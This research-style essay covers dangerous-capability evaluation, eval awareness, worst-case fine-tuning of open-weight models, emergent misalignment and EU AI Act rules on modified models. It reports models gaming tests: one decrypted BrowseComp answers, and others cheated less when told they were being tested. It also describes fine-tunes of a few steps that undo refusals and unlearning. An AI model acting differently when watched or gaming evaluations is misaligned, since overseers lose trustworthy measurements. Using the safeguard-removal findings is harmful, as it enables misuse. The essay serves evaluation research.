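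Evaluators then rely on other evidence. When Anthropic's tests of autonomous work became too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic based its judgment about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey's advantage over a benchmark is that employees see what the model does after months of practical elicitation on real work. But a survey of 16 people doesn't produce a dose-response curve, and there is no obvious way to attach a margin to its results.

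By November METR had much more non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is meant to be reached before a model becomes dangerous. If reviewers with extensive access can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, the uncertainty is larger than the gap between the best estimate and the threshold, and a modest elicitation gap would lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that the model is still below it.

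### When the model suspects a test

So far we have assumed that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. But it may behave differently when its input looks like a test, and its score can then be too high or too low.

A benchmark score can be too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Doing so took some skill, though not the skill BrowseComp measures.

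Scores for bad behavior can be too low when a model knows it is being tested. In November, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, then added a sentence at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. In log-odds the shifts are −1.92 and −0.16, so the sentence had about twelve times the effect on the newer model.

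The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence may also work partly as a hint to behave well, whatever the model believes about its situation. But other results point the same way. Fable 5.2 cheated close to 0% of the time in nearly all of the artificial environments built to tempt it, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring. An evaluator who used only those environments would have greatly overestimated its honesty.

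Evaluators can run each test with and without a sentence telling the model that it is being tested, and report the difference in scores. A large difference means that the model's beliefs about testing affect its score. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the model may already suspect a test without the sentence.

Reading a model's activations can help detect when it is aware of being tested. Anthropic's investigators use such tools to review transcripts from its behavioral audits, and count those in which awareness of a test seems to shape a real choice. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three slightly older models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior, or even in which direction. Without one, nobody can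 use the 43% figure to correct a score. METR (2026) had a related concern about an earlier model, Opus 4.6. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on that model, METR disagreed mainly because awareness of being tested may have weakened the alignment assessment.

A model may recognize a dangerous task as a test and do worse on it. It may still recognize the test when evaluators add prompts, attempts or better tools, so its scores can level off well below what it would achieve in real use. Fine-tuning rewards good answers during what looks like a test, so it can raise scores even if the model still recognizes the test. This is a reason to fine-tune on dangerous tasks even when better prompting no longer seems to raise scores.

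### Reporting what nobody tried

Published evaluations vary in how much of this they report. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released models. This makes sense for an upper estimate, since an attacker may find a way around the safeguards. But removing them doesn't necessarily remove reluctance the model itself has learned, so readers also need to know whether the testers used a helpful-only version and whether they fine-tuned it.

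Outside evaluators often have less access to a model than its developer does. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, plus information from Anthropic that included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR's own tests were a small supplement to that information. This access is enough to try many prompts and harnesses, but not to measure what a thief could do by steering or fine-tuning a stolen copy. Testers would have to rely on the developer's figures for that or leave it out.

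A reader can judge an upper estimate only if the evaluator says where the effort stopped. For the invented hacking test, that would mean reporting:

- the attacker it represents, and the access, skill and budget that this attacker has
- the score at each level of effort, including methods that failed
- the harness and its settings, especially how much of its own earlier reasoning the model could see
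- the number of fine-tuning examples, who wrote them, and how much the same training recovered in a locked copy
- the effect of telling the model that it was in a test
- the margin, with a separate figure for missed ability and for later methods
- the interventions that nobody tried, with the reason for each

The last item, the reason for skipping a method, is the easiest to leave out and often the most useful. Evaluators have a good reason to skip fine-tuning if the model is hosted, its provider sells no training service, and the test concerns only human attackers, because no user could fine-tune the model. If they skipped it for lack of time, readers should use a larger margin.

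## Estimating how far a released model can be modified

A developer that hosts a model decides how users can change it. Giving users more access leaves the developer less able to deal with misuse.

| Access | Interventions | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Prompts and in-context examples | Filter requests and answers, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning service | The same, plus training on uploaded examples | All of that, plus inspect the examples and test the new model before anyone uses it |
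| Weights | The same, plus steering and any training | Nothing about copies that people already have |

Stolen weights belong in the last row too, even if the developer never meant to release them.

A safety result applies only to the kind of access the testers had. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how the model scored on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The zero measured only the model's tendency to refuse, which a group with the weights can train away.

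Hosted services often filter requests and answers on the developer's servers, so a result that depends on those filters doesn't apply to a downloaded copy. Letting users fine-tune a hosted model can also weaken a safety result, even if they never get the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which as few as ten training examples overcame the refusals of GPT-3.5, a hosted model.

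### Resistance on a common scale

Che and colleagues also tested whether a model that resists one kind of intervention tends to resist others. They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone unlearning, which here meant training intended to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. Eight versions came from each of eight unlearning methods, and one was a public model. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge in eleven ways, five of which changed only the input and six of which changed the activations or the weights. They measured the rise in accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone cause harm.

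A model's results on a few of the eleven resistance tests reveal a good deal about its results on the rest. The team used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of the tests that account for most of the differences between models, and found that three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation.

This comes close to a common scale for resistance, but it needs three numbers, not one. The most important combination mainly separated the two fine-tunes aimed at the forgotten material from the other nine tests, so a model can resist prompts well but not fine-tuning. The 65 models also share one base model, and nearly all come in groups of eight from the same training run. This similarity makes it more likely that a small number of combinations will be enough.

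The second finding, which is easier to use, is that the better of the two fine-tunes recovered at least as much as the best of the five input tests on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed its own input test, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

A short fine-tune can therefore give a cautious estimate of what prompts could do, including prompts nobody has invented yet. Testing with prompts alone gives only a lower bound, because even the possible 20-token prompts are far too numerous to try. The estimate is useful for hosted models too, since the developer can fine-tune a private copy. In this study, changing activations or weights also took less computation than the best input tests.

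But the estimate isn't a guaranteed upper bound. One unfamiliar test produced five exceptions, and more such tests would probably produce others. On the original Llama model, which had not been trained to forget anything, the best input test reached 75%, compared with 71% for the best of the other six. Fine-tuning also scored below a good prompt on some of the locked models described earlier, so prompt tests are still worth running.

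### How long safeguards last

The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, in percent, for the original model and the best version from four of the unlearning methods. Guessing would score about 25%. The last column is a ten-point rating of general conversation.

| Model | No attack | Best input test | Best test on activations or weights | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
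| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Fine-tunes of at most 16 training steps and 128 examples recovered more than 30 points from every method that had left the model useful. On six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points. A model can relearn very little in one step, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. Someone who tested representation rerouting only with prompts would conclude that the knowledge was gone.

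Tamper attack resistance withstood attacks best, but the protected model's conversation rating fell from 7.8 to 1.2. A model that can barely hold a conversation is easy to keep safe, so durability results should always include a measure of general ability. *TamperBench* (2026) is a common test suite that scores both harmfulness and usefulness after an attack. Developers and researchers have proposed dozens of defenses in the past several years, and a shared suite makes it harder for them to choose attacks that favor their own. The suite also includes fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken safeguards unintentionally.

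Keeping the material out of the original training data seems to last longer than removing it afterward. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats from the data before training. The models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt.

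Partial filtering may achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved the biology text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

A claim that a safeguard survived fine-tuning is incomplete unless it includes the largest attack the testers tried. Fine-tuning can mean 16 steps or 10,000, which require very different amounts of data and money.

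### Worst-case fine-tuning before a release

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the risk of misuse by measuring how frequently the released version refuses requests. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published safety tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly did not include changes to activations or weights. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could turn the model into.

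OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods. They easily reduced the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0%, while general ability stayed about the same.

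| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before the extra training | Nearly all questions on one test | None |
| Effect of the extra training | Substantial gains on many tests | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point ahead on one internal test, behind on the others | Never ahead |
| Hardest tasks | Still below experts at finding errors in lab protocols | No success in simulated networks without hints |

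The difference between the two columns shows that how much a modification helps depends on what limits the model. The biology gains came mostly from removing refusals and from training the model to use a web browser. In cybersecurity there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. The model failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on good approaches, and it had already been trained extensively on the relevant skills.

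The team also tried other ways of raising the cybersecurity scores, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that solving 75% of the professional exercises would take 367 attempts per problem. An attacker studying published source code in private could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before then.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area, and OpenAI released the original. SecureBio, an outside group, helped run further biology tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with browsing.

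This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because Wallace and colleagues specified an attacker and tested the model that such an attacker might build. They may still have underestimated the attacker, since their datasets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not try further training on the kinds of documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A better harness could matter a lot, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. The result also covers only the methods of 2025, and people can apply later methods to the same weights.

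Another bias, in the opposite direction, exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, because the team gave this extra training to gpt-oss but not to the open models it was compared with. This makes the estimate of marginal risk, the increase over what people can already do, more cautious. It doesn't help with estimating absolute risk, the total harm the model makes possible. If each new release raises the best open score by two points, ten releases raise it by twenty, though no single developer adds much. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend that developers consider both kinds of risk.

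### Judging a release by program length

A worst-case study produces a list of scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a way to express a release's effect as one number, using program length. For a harmful task T and a target score δ, the number is

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

The first term is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score without any pretrained model. The second is the length of the shortest program that reaches it when the program can use the weights θ. If the difference is small, releasing the weights makes the task only slightly easier.

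As an invented example, suppose that the shortest program takes 50 million bits without the weights and 10,000 with them. The weights then supply nearly all of what an attacker needs. If the program with the weights also took almost 50 million bits, they would supply very little. This measure is useful for open models because, when a few thousand bits are enough to remove a model's refusals, that model gets almost the same value as one that never refused.

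No one can use this measure yet because both terms are hard to estimate. The first is the length of the shortest program that does the task without a pretrained model, and researchers have no good way to find that for a complex task. For the second, they can find only an upper bound. An evaluator might find a program of 10 million bits and conclude that the weights offer little help, even though an undiscovered program of 10,000 bits exists. This error makes a release look safer than it is. The difference between two upper bounds could also be too high or too low.

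Having no pretrained model at all is also a poor baseline, since attackers can already download several. A more useful quantity would be

C(T, δ | existing models) − C(T, δ | existing models and the new one)

This corresponds to marginal risk, and researchers could estimate both terms with the same methods. Both estimates would still be upper bounds, and a series of small differences could add up to a large one.

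Program length also doesn't measure the effort of finding the program, as the 208-bit mathematics adapter showed. This may matter less for released weights, because once one skilled group finds a modification, it can publish the result for everyone else to download. People have already posted "uncensored" versions of many open models. The attacker to plan for is therefore the most capable one willing to publish, rather than the typical person who downloads the model.

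### When narrow training changes broad behavior

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in unintended ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. This broad change did not appear when the requests in the training data explained that the user needed insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned something from the examples about what kind of assistant it was supposed to be.

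Much smaller fine-tunes can have the same effect. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with nine rank-1 adapters. They also built a steering vector from the model's activations, and adding it to the original model produced similar misaligned answers. Removing the vector's direction from models fine-tuned on different data made them much less misaligned.

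Prompts can also cause broad misbehavior, without changing any weights. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2025) placed narrow examples of bad behavior in the prompt and got harmful answers to unrelated questions.

These results fit the account by Bigelow and colleagues, in which examples in a prompt and steering vectors both raise the log-odds that a model adopts a persona. A set of insecure programs could have been written by a careless or malicious assistant, and a model that adopts that persona will also behave badly on other tasks. The three experiments used different models and data, so they don't show how much of one method is needed to match the effect of another.

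Testing a modified version of a released model only on the behavior someone trained is not enough, because broad side effects are common, as Ong and colleagues found with steering vectors. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its customer records could introduce such effects without noticing, unless it compares the original and fine-tuned models on questions far from its business.

### The European test for a modified model

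The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, but it doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

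If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. This can make the test much stricter. For a model with systemic risk that took 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold falls from about 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. Reaching the threshold takes roughly a third as much training data as the original model used. A modifier who crosses it has to provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier may also have to assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

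The Commission has been able to enforce these duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

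Many changes that have large effects use far less compute than the one-third threshold. The next table compares four of them. The first two compute figures are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Change | Share of the original training compute | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek R1-Zero | About 20% | 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition |
| Reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 | Probably under 10% | 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions |
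| Fine-tuning that undid unlearning | Less than a ten-millionth | More than 30 points on hazardous biology |
| Steering vector for consent in Llama 2 | No training | 57% to 83% consenting answers |

The third figure is a rough calculation. If each of the 16 steps used 64 texts of 512 tokens, the fine-tune processed about half a million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. To reach the threshold, someone modifying the model would have to process around ten million times as much text as this fine-tune did. Training accounts for only part of the gain in the o1 figures, because o1 also benefits from thinking longer when it answers.

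Compute is therefore a poor measure of how much a modification changes behavior. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns that the compute threshold may miss changes that use little compute but substantially alter a model's behavior and risks. But the threshold is only indicative, and the test of significant change takes priority. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines presume a significant change above one-third but leave the final judgment to the individual case. On that reading, a fine-tune that used little compute but restored a dangerous ability could still make whoever made it a provider.

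The compute threshold is also practical. Epoch AI points out that developers largely decide on training compute in advance, auditors can check it afterward, and it is comparable across organizations. Under a rule based only on effects, modifiers couldn't know whether the duties applied until they had trained the model and tested it widely. That would burden the many people who make harmless LoRA updates, and attackers would ignore the rule.

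The Commission admits that few modifications may meet its test at present and says that its approach may change. Its science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), organized the expert work that informed the guidelines. The main alternative to using compute is to measure the change directly by comparing the original and modified models on a fixed set of tests. A regulator could use compute to identify large modifications automatically and also require a short comparison when someone deliberately trains a model in a sensitive area, such as biology. Fine-tuning services would need separate treatment because the customer chooses the training examples while the provider usually keeps the weights. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification.

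Below the threshold, the original developer will usually be the only provider with duties for the model. The Commission shifts duties above the threshold because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This suggests that developers should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. Worst-case fine-tuning lets them foresee effects on the abilities they think to test, but the insecure-code experiment shows that a small fine-tune can change behavior a developer would have had little reason to check.
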